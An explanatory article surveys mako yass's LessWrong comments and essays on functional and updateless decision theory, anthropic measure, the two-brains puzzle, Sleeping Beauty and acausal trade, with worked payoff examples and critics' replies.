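# mako yass on decision theory, anthropic reasoning and the simulation argument in LessWrong discussions

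## Who is mako yass, and what are these discussions about?

mako yass is the pseudonym of a designer of information systems who has spent years arguing about decision theory and related puzzles, mostly on the web forum LessWrong. Decision theory is the study of how an agent ought to choose, given what it wants and what it believes. The arguments concern some odd corners of that subject: how to choose when a perfect copy of oneself faces the same choice, how likely one is to be this observer and not that one, and whether the world around us is a simulation. LessWrong grew up around the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of research into the dangers of AI. Some of its users treat these puzzles as practical ones, since a mind that runs on a computer could really be copied.

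mako yass's self-descriptions are short and keep changing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, makoyass uses the description "Information system designer" and directs readers to LessWrong for the conceptual and AI writing. An earlier version of that bio used "longtermist writer", someone who puts great weight on the far future, and recommended the LessWrong profile for its "interesting frontier (fringe) stuff". On LessWrong, mako yass was once a "social system designer" and most recently "R&Ds human systems". Much of the design work is about helping people reach agreement. It includes a game for practising negotiation and a proposal for a forum where people could share sensitive research without leaking it.

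These discussions are a patchy record of mako yass's philosophy. LessWrong's topic page *Anthropics* lists two longer pieces, an essay from December 2021 and a science-fiction story about the same problem, *The Mirror Chamber*. Most of the rest is comments, often a paragraph or less, and "quick takes", in which mako yass posts half-formed ideas and other users criticise them. Profile pages list the comments together, quoting a line or two from the other person and usually not naming them, so a reader often sees only half of a conversation.

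mako yass's views have also changed over time, so the comments should not be read as parts of one system. In *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding* (2021), mako yass leaned towards the idea that an observer's weight depends on mass or energy. By 2025 mako yass preferred a rule based on the length of computer programs, and reported no longer having an older intuition that complex brains have more experience than other things do.

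### Deciding alongside a copy

The main decision theories give different answers to the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Two players sit in separate rooms, and each either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 2. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The second player is a perfect copy of the first, with the same beliefs, goals and way of reasoning.

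Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act with the best causal effects. An agent who follows CDT reasons that nothing it does in its room can affect what its copy does in the other. If the copy cooperates, the agent gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If the copy defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better by 1 in both cases, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way, so both get 1.

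Under functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, yet both show 7,336 when someone enters 6,288 + 1,048, and it makes no sense to imagine only one of them getting a different sum. An FDT agent thinks of itself and its copy in the same way. Because one procedure produces both choices, one can't cooperate while the other defects. They get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they defect, so the agent cooperates. In the paper's own version, two CDT agents leave with $1,000 each and two FDT agents with $1,000,000 each.

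Like FDT, evidential decision theory (EDT) leads to cooperation here. EDT says that one should choose the act one would be happiest to learn one had chosen. Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish the two theories with an imaginary world in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An EDT agent abstains because taking up smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes because the lesion does not run or model anyone's decision procedure, so the correlation gives no reason to abstain. The copy matters to an FDT agent because it computes the same thing, and a statistical link alone would not be enough.

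mako yass's own account of FDT is looser and more sweeping. To practise it, mako yass wrote, one has to be aware that one's decisions "will be mirrored by others", and under FDT "there is no such thing as an independent agent". On this account the theory formalises an idea that keeps coming back in human thought, and Kant was reaching for it with the categorical imperative, the demand that one act only on principles one could want everybody to follow. That is a good way into the theory, though it hides a difficulty. With an exact copy the mirroring is certain by construction. With a stranger, somebody has to show that the two procedures are alike enough for one choice to settle the other.

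Philosophers have a more basic complaint, which usually comes up over Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a box only if she expects the agent to leave behind a second box holding $1,000. In a variant, both boxes are transparent. *On Functional Decision Theory* grants that people who take one box mostly end up rich and people who take both mostly leave with $1,000, but maintains that taking both is still rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one. Yudkowsky and Soares answered the general charge that such problems reward irrationality by arguing that the predictor responds only to what the agent will do, not to how the agent decides, so anyone can collect by predictably taking one box. The critic asks which act is best once the boxes are in front of you, while Yudkowsky and Soares ask which way of deciding leaves people better off.

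Updateless decision theory (UDT), proposed by the LessWrong writer Wei Dai, explicitly uses that second standard. A UDT agent chooses the policy that looks best from its standpoint before making any observations, and then follows it. In the dilemma above, it cooperates, as an FDT agent does. A modified game shows what UDT adds. A fair coin decides which copy moves first, and the other copy watches that move before making its own. If you are second and have just seen your copy cooperate, defecting gets you 3 and cooperating gets you 2, so an agent who takes the observation as given will defect.

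A UDT agent compares whole policies from the standpoint of the moment before the toss. "Cooperate when first, and repay cooperation when second" yields 2 whichever way the coin lands. "Cooperate when first, and exploit cooperation when second" yields 3 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 1.5. No policy can average more than 2, since the two players never get more than 4 between them. So the agent cooperates even after seeing the copy cooperate, although exploiting it would then yield 1 more.

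"UDT" has stood for several different proposals, and "FDT" came in later as a less ambiguous name for the central group of them, so one should not read much into which label a casual comment uses. People also still dispute whether UDT is a rival to the older theories. On one reading, CDT and EDT are about which act is best and UDT is about which policy is best, so they answer different questions and need not conflict. The LessWrong essay *coherent care* lays out that reading in order to argue against it.

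Most of this debate takes place outside universities. Wei Dai remarked in *Wei Dai's Shortform* that UDT had no following in academia. Another user replied by quoting the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who doubted that anyone had written up these theories precisely enough for them to count as real competitors. The same user pointed to academic work from 1990 and 2010 that appears similar, and asked how large LessWrong's own blind spots might be. That question is relevant to mako yass, who largely takes FDT-like reasoning for granted.

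Acausal trade is the most ambitious use of that reasoning. According to the LessWrong page *Acausal Trade*, two agents who cannot affect or contact each other may still cooperate if each can predict the other's choices. Each does something the other values because it expects the other to do the same. They don't need to be copies of each other or share the same goals. mako yass thinks such trade is possible without certainty about which other agents exist, and has defended the idea at some length.

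### Why people worried about AI cared about this

Decision theory was unusually prominent in early work on AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm. One LessWrong thread opened with the suggestion that this was a fluke, and that hardly anyone in the field would have taken up the subject if Yudkowsky hadn't happened to care about it. The evidence given was that the big AI companies rarely mention decision theory in public, and that academic philosophers, who study it for their own reasons, show little interest in UDT.

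mako yass disagreed: "I think it's not a fluke at all." Decision theory offered a "formal-seeming" way to think about the behaviour of artificial agents long before anyone had built one. People who hope to stop a problem before it arrives have to believe they can do mathematics about it in advance, and here was some mathematics. It also brought a picture along with it. mako yass compares the idealised agent to the sorcerer's apprentice's enchanted broom, which arrives already strong and carries out its instructions with explosive energy and complete literalness. Anyone who thinks of AI in that way will find it inherently dangerous. The most forceful advocate of AI safety was therefore bound to be somebody steeped in decision theory, or, as mako yass put it, "Eliezer exists in every timeline."

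This explains why the subject was persuasive, but not whether it was accurate. The wording is critical of the analogy with idealised agents, which "smuggles in" the apprentice picture, and "formal-seeming" is mildly critical too. Another user in the thread gave a more charitable explanation, saying that before large language models, it seemed more likely that general intelligence had a simple algorithmic core, and decision theory was an obvious place to look for one.

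The history in the same thread is evidence against part of mako yass's claim. Yudkowsky withheld his new theory for a time to test other people's ability, dropped hints, and set colleagues to work out what it was. None of them got close until UDT appeared on LessWrong. Since even people looking for a theory of this kind did not converge on it, UDT in particular seems to have depended on who happened to be around. This is weaker evidence against the broader claim that people who worried early about AI would have turned to decision theory of some sort.

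### Which copy are you?

Copies raise a second problem, which has to do with belief. Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that one exists as an observer in some particular position. It has nothing to do with the company Anthropic. (mako yass once looked up the phrase "anthropic sabotage" and was sad to find that it meant sabotaging the company, and was not "a hot new metaphysical exploit".)

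Suppose a machine makes three exact copies of you while you sleep. The original wakes in a blue room and the copies wake in three red ones. All four have the same memories, and none has opened their eyes yet. If you are one of the four, how likely is it that your room is red? Most people would say 3/4, since three of the four rooms are red. That answer assumes you are equally likely to be any of the four, which the story doesn't guarantee.

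The answer leaves out anthropic measure, the weight a physical system carries in the probability that you are that system. The probability of being a given observer is that observer's measure divided by the total measure of everyone you might be. With equal measures, the chance of a red room is 3/4. If the original carried as much measure as the three copies put together, the chance would be 1/2. mako yass calls whatever determines these weights "measure binding", and uses the case of two brains built in very different ways to argue that we need a theory of it.

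The weights affect which bets a person should take. Suppose each of the four, before looking, can buy a ticket for 60 cents that pays $1 if their room is red. Someone who cares only about their own winnings should buy it if the probability of red is 3/4, since the ticket is then worth 75 cents, and refuse if it is 1/2, since the ticket is then worth 50 cents. mako yass has this sort of case in mind when telling a commenter that anthropic reasoning would not be worth talking about if it had no bearing on decisions.

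The decision theory above offers a way to avoid the question. If the four share their winnings and know that they will all choose alike, they can compare the total cost with the total payout, without knowing the chance of being anyone in particular. Four tickets cost $2.40 and three of them pay out, for $3.00, so they should buy. *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, an essay on Reducing Suffering, adopted a similar view in a new ending added in 2015, which says that most of anthropic reasoning becomes unnecessary if you think of yourself as all your copies at once. This approach is harder to use for selfish agents who want to know what will happen to *them*, and mako yass's two brains are selfish by stipulation.

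mako yass eventually settled on the universal distribution as the source of the weights. This is the prior, or starting set of probabilities, used in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction. Solomonoff induction treats each hypothesis as a computer program that outputs the observations one would make if the hypothesis were true. A hypothesis whose shortest program is *L* bits long gets a weight proportional to 2^(−*L*), which is the chance of producing that exact program by tossing a coin *L* times. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a hypothesis that needs 100 bits gets 2^10, or 1,024, times the weight of one that needs 110. One then discards every program whose output conflicts with what one has seen and makes predictions from the weights of the rest.

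This is a precise form of Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. Only the length of the rule matters, however large or strange the world it generates, and mako yass relies heavily on this point in arguing that we probably live in a simulation. By 2025 mako yass was applying the same weights to observers, believing that "the anthropic prior just is the universal distribution". Roughly, if it takes 10 fewer bits to pick out one observer's experience from the physics of the world than to pick out another's, you are 1,024 times as likely to be the first observer.

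## How likely are you to be the heavier of two brains?

In *We need a theory of anthropic measure binding*, mako yass imagines that you know you are one of two brains but can't tell which. One is an older model with twice the mass of the other. The other consists of three small brains that run in step and share one body, so that a fault in one does no harm. The two brains face different fates and have to prepare in different ways, and each cares only about its own outcome. mako yass asks what probability you should assign to being the heavier brain.

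mako yass had already told much the same puzzle as fiction in *The Mirror Chamber*, whose two characters, Paper and Scissors, can't tell which of them has the larger brain. Some readers of the later essay doubted that the question has an answer, partly because the right number seems to depend on how bets are paid. A user called ike called it meaningless, since probabilities should be about what one expects to experience. mako yass replied with a version that is harder to wave away. Suppose you find a pair of mirrors and use them to read the model number on the back of your head. How likely are you to see the heavier brain's number?

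### Four answers

Each answer comes from a rule for weighting the two brains. If one counts objects, the heavy brain is one and the other is three, so the chance of being the heavy one is 1/(1 + 3), or 1/4. If one goes by mass, the heavy brain has twice the mass of the three small brains combined, so the chance is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. What mako yass calls the force theory weights each brain by what it can do. Both command the same strength, labour and votes, so their weights are equal and the chance is 1/2. The pattern theory also gives 1/2, because both brains run nearly the same computation and, on this view, nothing else about them matters.

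mako yass gives no payoffs, so the ones below are invented, to show what depends on the answer. Preparing for the heavy brain's fate is worth 10 if you are the heavy brain and nothing if you aren't. Preparing for the other fate is worth 15 if you are the other brain and nothing if you aren't.

| Theory | Weights (heavy : triple) | Chance of being the heavy brain | Expected value of preparing for the heavy brain's fate | Expected value of preparing for the other fate |
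|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 1 : 3 | 1/4 | 2.5 | 11.25 |
| Mass | 2 : 1 | 2/3 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Force | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Pattern | 1 : 1 | 1/2 | 5 | 7.5 |

The two preparations are equally good if you have a 60% probability of being the heavier brain. The probability is higher than that only under the mass theory, so only someone who accepts that theory should prepare for the heavy brain's fate.

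mako yass had in mind the kind of redundancy used in flight computers, where three machines receive the same inputs, compute separately, and output the majority result. Whether that makes three minds may depend on how often they vote. In *Quantity of experience*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2006) considers similar circuits in duplicated brains. He thinks there is still only one experience if the copies merge their results after every elementary operation, because a single logic gate is too simple to have an experience, but that each copy has its own if they run separately for long enough. So a count theorist might say 1/4 for a brain that votes only before moving a muscle, and 1/2 for one that votes at every gate.

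### Is 1/2 the neutral answer?

mako yass calls 1/2 the naive answer, and says that ignoring how the brains are built is hard to defend. The force theory, on this account, changes the subject. Two brains with equal power can bargain as equals, but that doesn't tell you how likely you are to find yourself looking out of one of them. An agent that cared only about bargaining power could follow the force theory consistently. People are partly selfish, so they still need to know which brain they are.

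The case against the pattern theory has two parts. First, mako yass sees no reason to think that nature merges identical computations. A simulation short of computing power might do so, running the computation shared by the two brains once and attaching the labels "heavy" and "three of them". Our universe may well be a simulation, but there has to be a basic physical reality at some level, and we will need a theory of measure for that. Second, if the universe is very large, nearly every possible experience happens somewhere. If identical experiences count only once, common ones get no more weight than rare ones, and since there are more distinct ways for things to be strange than ordinary, you should expect a life that defies statistics.

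A user called Owlteeth, who found the pattern theory intuitive, asked why a simulation's capabilities should tell us what basic reality can't do. mako yass conceded that the passage did not conclusively refute the theory. It was meant to lay out the reasoning behind the theory so that readers could spot the mistake in their own reasoning. mako yass was also unsure about the weirdness argument, and wondered whether a pattern theory, followed far enough, might explain quantum physics.

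Bostrom had already made a sharper version of the weirdness argument. Suppose the background radiation of space is 2.7 kelvin. Nearly everyone who measures it sees 2.7, but a few observers see 3.1. In an infinite universe, both experiences certainly occur. If duplicates count once, there are as many distinct experiences of seeing 3.1 as of seeing 2.7, so a reading of 2.7 is no longer evidence that the temperature is 2.7. He also pointed out that nobody in such a universe could ever cause pain, since every possible pain would already exist somewhere.

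The pattern theory has no easy answer to this objection. But the objection shows only that repetition must count for something, which a count theorist can accept as easily as a mass theorist.

A reader of *The Mirror Chamber* who once posted as Manfred gave another defence of 1/2, based on symmetry rather than patterns. Manfred argued that if you can't tell anything about your brain's mass by thinking, you shouldn't assign probabilities as though you could. Suppose one copy of you wakes on Monday with a big brain and another on Tuesday with a small one. Manfred thought "it is probably Monday, because big brains are likelier" was no better an argument than "my brain is probably small, because Tuesdays are likelier".

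A user called Ape in the coat made a similar point with two cars. A father will drive his child to another town in either a blue electric car with three passenger seats or a red petrol car with one. Many facts could affect which car he takes, such as a flat battery or a liking for red. But a child who knows only that there are two cars should say 1/2 for each, and has no grounds for concluding that the universe "cares more" about red cars or about seats. *Antropocentric Bias*, a philosophy paper, makes the related criticism that anthropic reasoning as a whole fails to connect with the selection effects that statisticians study.

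This is a good objection to anyone who is confident of 2/3, but it is a weaker defence of 1/2. The child already exists, and the father will pick a car. Nobody picked a brain and put you in it, so there is no hidden process to be ignorant about, and no obvious reason to divide the possibilities by car rather than by seat. Equal division also has trouble with Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form briefly by chance, complete with false memories. *Indifference and Bias in Self Locating Probability* (2026) discusses them. If science implied that most observers with your evidence were Boltzmann brains, an equal split would push you either to doubt the science or to conclude that you are hallucinating on a massive scale.

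### From number to mass

mako yass told Manfred that mass was never supposed to be the intuitive answer. Number is the intuitive answer, and the argument for mass starts from it. The step is easiest to see with the Ebborians, the flat creatures in Eliezer Yudkowsky's story *Where Physics Meets Experience*, whose brains have a thickness and can be sliced into copies. Slicing a thick brain in two makes two brains. If only number matters, the measure doubles when the cut is completed, although nobody has added any matter and neither half feels anything. If mass matters, the thick brain already had double measure before the cut.

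Bostrom considered almost the same operation but reached a different conclusion. He imagined a computer made of copper wire, running a conscious mind, and split every wire lengthwise with a sheet of insulation. He held that the insulation creates a second experience, because without it the two halves could not have computed different things. He also thought that with leaky insulation or unreliable parts there could be a fractional quantity of experience, such as 0.85 of a mind. So a count theorist can avoid the sudden jump from one experience to two without appealing to mass, which removes much of the reason to appeal to it.

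Manfred also objected that the mass theory draws a boundary in the wrong place. To say that a bigger brain contains more of you, one has to treat part of it, such as the left half of every neuron, as a reasoner in its own right. The right halves then become part of that reasoner's surroundings, connected to it by an enormous channel of inputs and outputs. But nobody notices such a channel, and we think of ourselves as the whole brain, whatever its size. mako yass replied that one can weigh a bucket of water without distinguishing the molecules, and that people did so for thousands of years before they knew molecules existed. That seems a fair answer to the objection about boundaries, but it doesn't address the argument from symmetry, because it doesn't explain why mass should determine how likely you are to be a particular brain.

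### Measure and moral concern

mako yass thinks the same quantity determines how much a mind matters. The essay introduces a "compassion measure", the rate at which something that certainly isn't you can experience suffering or joy, and proposes that it is basically the weight that sets your chance of being that thing. The support for this is personal, as mako yass reports caring about others in proportion to their anthropic measure and assumes that other humans do the same. If this is right, building a heaven for minds with almost no measure would be, in mako yass's words, "a catastrophic waste". A user called Signer agreed that the two quantities are the same but reversed the explanation, arguing that the weights simply are how much we care and don't measure any further fact.

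The link makes one objection to the mass theory much more serious. Nora Belrose, who agreed that the force and pattern theories fail, pointed out that under a mass or energy theory a more efficient version of a mind has less measure even if it has the same experiences. If measure is also moral weight, moving a million happy digital people onto chips with half the mass would destroy half of their happiness without any of them noticing. Belrose suggested basing measure on information throughput instead, so that a system able to process more bits per second has more measure and parallel copies of one computation all count. Belrose dropped this idea about a year later, persuaded by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy that the number of copies of an agent has no general definition. On Kosoy's approach, as Belrose understood it, you should act as if you were whichever brain has the worse prospects.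 mako yass found this rule hard to accept and worried that it would let bizarre worst cases determine decisions. Belrose answered that the rule guards against the worst of a limited set of probability distributions, not the worst world anyone can imagine.

The user avturchin wanted to weight brains by the energy they spend on computation. Dividing that energy by the smallest amount any computation could use gives the number of minimal computations in the brain. This improves on mass by leaving out inert parts such as bone or a computer's casing. It might also deal with Boltzmann brains, if they use 10 to 30 orders of magnitude less energy than the roughly one watt that avturchin allowed for human thought. mako yass liked the idea but asked what makes energy count as computational, since the particles in a brain are always pushing on one another and holding their bonds, and that motion has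 the shape of the computation too. mako yass also doubted that the orderly parts of the universe hold more energy in total than all the Boltzmann brains. Belrose's objection to mass applies here too, because an efficient chip uses less energy.

jollybard, another user, thought that all of this rested on an unanswered question: what does it mean for a physical system to run an algorithm? An algorithm has to handle inputs it never actually receives, so recognising one in a lump of matter means considering what would have happened otherwise. jollybard argued that only an agent with incomplete knowledge can do that. The universe as a whole can't, so there is no correct answer about where measure binds. mako yass allowed that measure might be something agents construct, and wondered whether it even makes sense for an agent's goals to refer to "I". If they can't, the two brains would stop asking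 which one they are and cooperate for the sake of whatever their theory says is important. But jollybard's argument moves rather quickly from how we recognise algorithms to whether they are there. Bostrom's wires also depend on what would have happened. Block the upper half of an unsplit wire and the current flows round through the lower half, and that is a fact about copper whether or not anybody is uncertain.

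### From mass to program length

mako yass's own position was already unsettled. An April Fools' Day essay written a couple of years before, *I found a wild explanation for two big anomalies in metaphysics*, took panpsychism as the starting assumption. Someone with Alzheimer's disease can lose memory and symbolic thought, mako yass argued there, and we don't doubt that there is still experience. We link experience to intelligent behaviour only because the one thing we know to have experience, ourselves, happens to behave that way, and "Your dataset has only one element." Yet the essay also called panpsychism unlikely as a conclusion. Most of what exists is dead clouds of hydrogen, and here we are, alive. Its way out was a theory in which simulators concentrate measure in living things.

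In December 2021 mako yass was "mostly a mass-energy theorist", still thought panpsychism "not to be completely true", and couldn't explain why a mass theorist should turn out to be a biological brain. mako yass then replied to a commenter who thought there was no rational theory to find, guessing that we would end up falling back on Solomonoff induction and, apparently while still typing, working out that this could be done by weighting each possible location by how complex its description has to be. "This feels like most of the solution," mako yass wrote, while admitting gaps. The new talk of complexity puzzled Belrose, who had understood mako yass to hold that more matter means more measure.

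By 2025 mako yass was declaring for panpsychism outright and treating the universal distribution as the prior over who one is. In a Mirror Chamber case, mako yass would hold the physics fixed and look for the shortest "translator" for each brain, meaning a program that takes in the physical state of the world and puts out the experience in question. The probability then comes from "the inverse K". K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that does the job. Taken literally, an inverse would be 1/K, and translators of 1,000 and 1,001 bits would give almost even odds. The standard weight is 2^(−K). If brain A takes one bit less to locate than brain B, then

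2^(−K_A) / 2^(−K_B) = 2^(K_B − K_A) = 2^1 = 2,

so the odds are 2 to 1 and your chance of being A is 2/3. Only the difference in length matters.

That is also the mass theorist's number, and mass might matter here too. Suppose the translator finds a brain by giving a point in space. A brain with twice the volume contains twice as many suitable points, which gives it an advantage of one bit. If the translator instead finds each brain by a landmark, such as the body it controls, size makes no difference and the answer is 1/2. If each of the three small brains needs its own address and all the addresses are equally long, the answer is 1/4. The lengths also depend on the programming language, and changing the language can easily shift them by more than one bit. The universal distribution turns description lengths into odds, but the lengths have to come from somewhere else, and no general procedure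 can compute K. A person with no idea which translator is shorter would again answer 1/2.

mako yass doesn't claim that this prior is correct, only that it is minimal, a "formal definition of a humble prior" with no extra assumptions about how experience works. Its inventor was less satisfied. In *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”*, Wei Dai describes the use of the universal distribution for anthropics as an idea that Dai came up with and then moved away from, even before UDT. One difficulty bears directly on the two brains, which have to prepare for the future. The prior gives a weight to each moment of experience, but doesn't settle which later moment will be yours. If someone copies you today and copies the copy tomorrow, it doesn't tell you whether to expect to be the original with probability 1/2 or 1/3.

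### Can you tell how much measure you have?

The 2025 view also relies on the claim that nobody can perceive their own measure. According to mako yass, you can report what your experience is like but not how much of it there is, because the behaviour of matter explains everything you say and measure plays no part in that. We therefore have little or no evidence that brains have more measure than other things. Moral concern also no longer depends on measure alone. The amount of pain or pleasure in a system is its measure multiplied by a "basically arbitrary behaviourist criterion" for what enhanced future humans will want to empathise with, so a panpsychist need not worry much about rocks.

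The triple brain is a good test of mako yass's claim about perception, which holds up well as a claim about introspection. Suppose somebody switches off one of the three small brains. The other two still agree, so the vote doesn't change and the body says the same thing. On the count theory, the triple brain has lost a third of its measure, and your chance of being the heavy brain has risen from 1/4 to 1/3. On the mass theory, that chance has risen from 2/3 to 3/4. Nobody inside could notice either change. Bostrom accepts the same consequence for pain, which on his account could fall from 1 unit to 0.3 without feeling any different.

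Saying that we have no evidence is a bigger step. You can't see the odds in a lottery, but the winning ticket is still some evidence about them. If nearly all measure is in brains on one theory and a billionth of it on another, and being a brain is like a draw from everything that exists, then a single draw favours the first theory by about a billion to one. That was the worry in the April Fools' essay. mako yass now attributes that worry partly to the sharpshooter fallacy, painting the target around the bullet hole, although the same essay had argued that living things are not an arbitrary category. In a comment there, avturchin suggested counting only observers who can think about anthropics. Hydrogen can't wonder what it is, so on either theory anyone who wonders will be something like a brain and shouldn't be surprised to find that out.

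That would save panpsychism, but it needs its own argument. mako yass wants measure to set the odds between brain A and brain B, but not between a brain and a cloud of gas. Under ordinary Solomonoff induction, a theory loses credit for giving the experience you are having a small share of the weight, even if one then excludes the gas because it doesn't produce that experience.

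## How should an agent decide when copies or distant strangers reason the same way?

The user Dagon, one of the readers who doubted that the two-brains puzzle has an answer, replied "Undefined" to mako yass's question. Dagon thought a belief has to help you predict what will happen, so you can't choose a probability until you know what evidence would settle the question or how the bets will pay.

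Another user, gwillen, supported this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first of the two awakenings so that she never knows which one she is in. The problem is what probability she should give to heads when she wakes.

Suppose she can pay *x* dollars for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. If the researchers sell her a ticket at every awakening, she buys one on heads and two on tails, so her expected profit is

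½(1 − *x*) + ½(−2*x*) = ½ − 1½*x*,

and she should buy at any price below 1/3. If they sell her only one ticket per experiment, her expected profit is ½(1 − *x*) + ½(−*x*) = ½ − *x*, and she should buy at any price below 1/2. The coin is the same in both cases. gwillen concluded that if a probability is a claim about which bets you would take, Beauty doesn't have a unique one.

mako yass knew the case and thought the essay had ruled it out, because the two brains "need to know their position". Beauty's winnings all go into one purse. Each brain keeps its own, and cares about nobody else's. A commenter called jollybard put the point to Dagon as a question: should the bigger brain receive a million dollars, or do you not care? mako yass was short with Dagon, and accused Dagon of making excuses to ignore any surprising problem, but conceded more to gwillen. Perhaps such probabilities have no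 definite values, mako yass allowed, but we have no reliable way of telling them apart from ordinary ones.

Selfishness removes the shared purse, but gwillen's problem returns when anyone tries to check whether a brain's odds were good. One could repeat the experiment many times and sell tickets that pay $1 if the holder is the heavy brain. Half the tickets would win if one were sold per body, a quarter if one were sold per separate brain, and two thirds if they were sold in proportion to mass. Those are the rival answers to the original puzzle. mako yass's question about what a selfish brain should expect is a real one, but no betting record could answer it, because you need one of the theories to know how many tickets to sell.

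JBlack, another commenter, thought the puzzle was a decision under uncertainty with nothing specially anthropic about it. JBlack asked whether one, two or four people are deciding if the two kinds of brain are sure to think the same thoughts and make the same decision, and whether the number matters. mako yass agreed that it was a decision under uncertainty, since anthropic reasoning that guided no decisions would be "just angels dancing on pinheads". JBlack accepted that, but still thought people couldn't agree on how many decisions were being made, or by whom.

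### Agents without an "I"

mako yass's doubt about whether an agent's goals can refer to "I" comes from a passage that mako yass wrote for the essay, cut as too speculative and then posted in the comments. It takes the critics' side to some extent. Without an "I", the chance of being one brain or the other would drop out of the decision, much as it does for Beauty when she bets to maximise her total winnings. She may have an opinion about which day it is, but she follows one policy on every day and her opinion makes no difference to it.

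This is the closest mako yass comes to the updateless approach, in which an agent chooses a policy before learning which situation it is in. The two aren't quite the same, since an updateless agent can still be selfish.

Agents that give up "I" still need to weight the brains, however. In the invented payoffs for the two-brains puzzle, preparing for the heavy brain's fate is worth 10 to the heavy brain, and preparing for the other fate is worth 15 to the other brain. Both brains follow the same policy. If they count equally, they should prepare for the second fate, since 15 is more than 10. If the heavy brain counts double, they should prepare for the first, since 2 × 10 is more than 15. A selfish mass theorist would make that same choice by the same arithmetic. mako yass anticipated this and admitted that such agents would still depend on a theory of "cosmological measure", which has its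 own open problems, though "perhaps there are fewer".

Belrose recommended a more thorough solution, Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, which Belrose described as deflating anthropic probabilities and shifting the focus to an agent's values and decision theory. Sleeping Beauty shows how values could determine an agent's choice. Suppose she can buy a ticket at every awakening. If she wants the largest total, she should pay up to 1/3, as before. If she wants the largest average per awakening, the two losing tickets on tails count as one, and she should pay up to 1/2. The two Beauties agree on every fact about the experiment and differ only in what they want. mako yass's agent without an "I" still relies on a theory of the cosmos to find out who is important, whereas these Beauties have no further facts to find out.

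mako yass later described an agent who would need the weights without being selfish. The philosopher John Rawls asked people to choose the rules of their society from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who in it they would be. mako yass imagines someone who extends the veil to every observer that exists, as if "the same eternal actor" were playing every part in a play. Such a person would want to satisfy everybody's preferences, and would need some way of counting and weighting everybody. A selfish brain needs measure to know who it is, and this person needs it to know how much each part in the play should count.

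### Planning for the worse case

Belrose also suggested doing without a single probability. In Kosoy's theory, infra-Bayesianism, an agent that can't settle on one probability distribution keeps a set of them. It finds each option's lowest expected value across the set, then picks the option for which that value is highest.

Suppose an agent takes all the rival theories of the two brains seriously, so its chance of being the heavy one lies anywhere from 1/4 to 2/3. With the payoffs above, preparing for the heavy brain's fate is worth at least 10 × 1/4, or 2.5, and preparing for the other brain's fate is worth at least 15 × 1/3, or 5. The agent prepares for the other brain's fate because that option has the higher minimum, and it doesn't need to decide which theory is true.

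Belrose's short version of the rule, to act as if you were the brain with the worse prospects, is a little too simple. If the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, each preparation might be worth nothing, and the agent can't use the rule to choose between them unless it is willing to choose at random. If it prepares for the heavy brain's fate with probability 0.6, its expected value is 6 whichever brain it is.

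mako yass worried about two bizarre cases, Boltzmann brains and worlds ruled by "fantastical devils with literally no supporters". Belrose answered the worry about Boltzmann brains by pointing to a fairness condition in Kosoy's theory, which excludes worlds where somebody runs you with false memories or where your past actions don't match your policy. The devils matter only if some distribution in the set gives them a lot of weight. Anyone who dislikes the pessimism can replace it with optimism, or perhaps aim for the best result at the tenth percentile, though this gives up the worst-case guarantee.

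This deals with the devils, but the result depends heavily on the choice of the set. The agent in the example above got a clear answer because the set ran from 1/4 to 2/3, and those limits came from the theories of measure that the method was supposed to make unnecessary. mako yass also rejected the reason for giving up on measure. Under Kosoy's approach, all that matters is whether the computation behind your experience runs somewhere. mako yass thought it also made sense to ask how often it runs, averaging over possible universes and giving the simpler ones more weight, and put the result at about 0.1^10^10^10^10.

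### Is FDT a version of Kant's rule?

Few of mako yass's recorded comments mention FDT or UDT by name. The fullest is the Effective Altruism Forum comment that interprets FDT as a formal version of Kant's categorical imperative. It replied to *ubuntu ethics and ea bridging worldviews*, a post about the southern African philosophy of Ubuntu and its saying "I am because we are". In decision-theoretic terms, mako yass took the saying to mean that I am a certain way because our class of agents is a certain way. The comment also wondered whether this interpretation works in the original language, and described culture, norms and contracts as less abstract implementations of the same idea.

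Kant's rule and FDT differ when the other player isn't reasoning. If you play the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, the rock will cooperate whatever you do, so defecting gets you 3 and cooperating gets you 2. An FDT agent that expects to meet only the rock will defect. Kant's rule is to act only on principles you could want everyone to act on, and it still applies when your opponent is a rock. FDT instead bases the decision on which other choices actually depend on yours. If none do, it recommends whatever gives you the highest payoff.

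mako yass's own example stays within those limits, since it is about not defecting against *other FDT agents*. With strangers, the difficulty is still to show that their choices follow one's own. A contract avoids it by giving the other side a reason to cooperate that both can see, which makes it a substitute for FDT as much as an implementation of it.

### Trading with strangers in other universes

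In *help me understand how do multiverse acausal trades work*, a LessWrong user asked whether an agent could trade with one it only imagines in another universe. For example, an agent that wants the multiverse full of triangles might do something the imagined agent would like, hoping that agent will make triangles in return. The poster objected that natural selection should eliminate agents who spend resources this way. The poster also argued that for every universe that rewards an act, another rewards not doing it, so an agent needs some way to decide which counts for more.

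mako yass has argued in a separate discussion that Darwinian competition belongs to creatures who are bad at information technology. On this view, beings who can't prove their beliefs to others make poor trading partners, and asking "what would make me stronger" works better than "a bunch of idiots actually killing each other". This is a good reason to expect trustworthy agents to do well among neighbours, but a weaker reason to expect them to trade with other universes, because nobody nearby will reward them for it. An advanced civilization might be secure enough to spend its resources as it likes.

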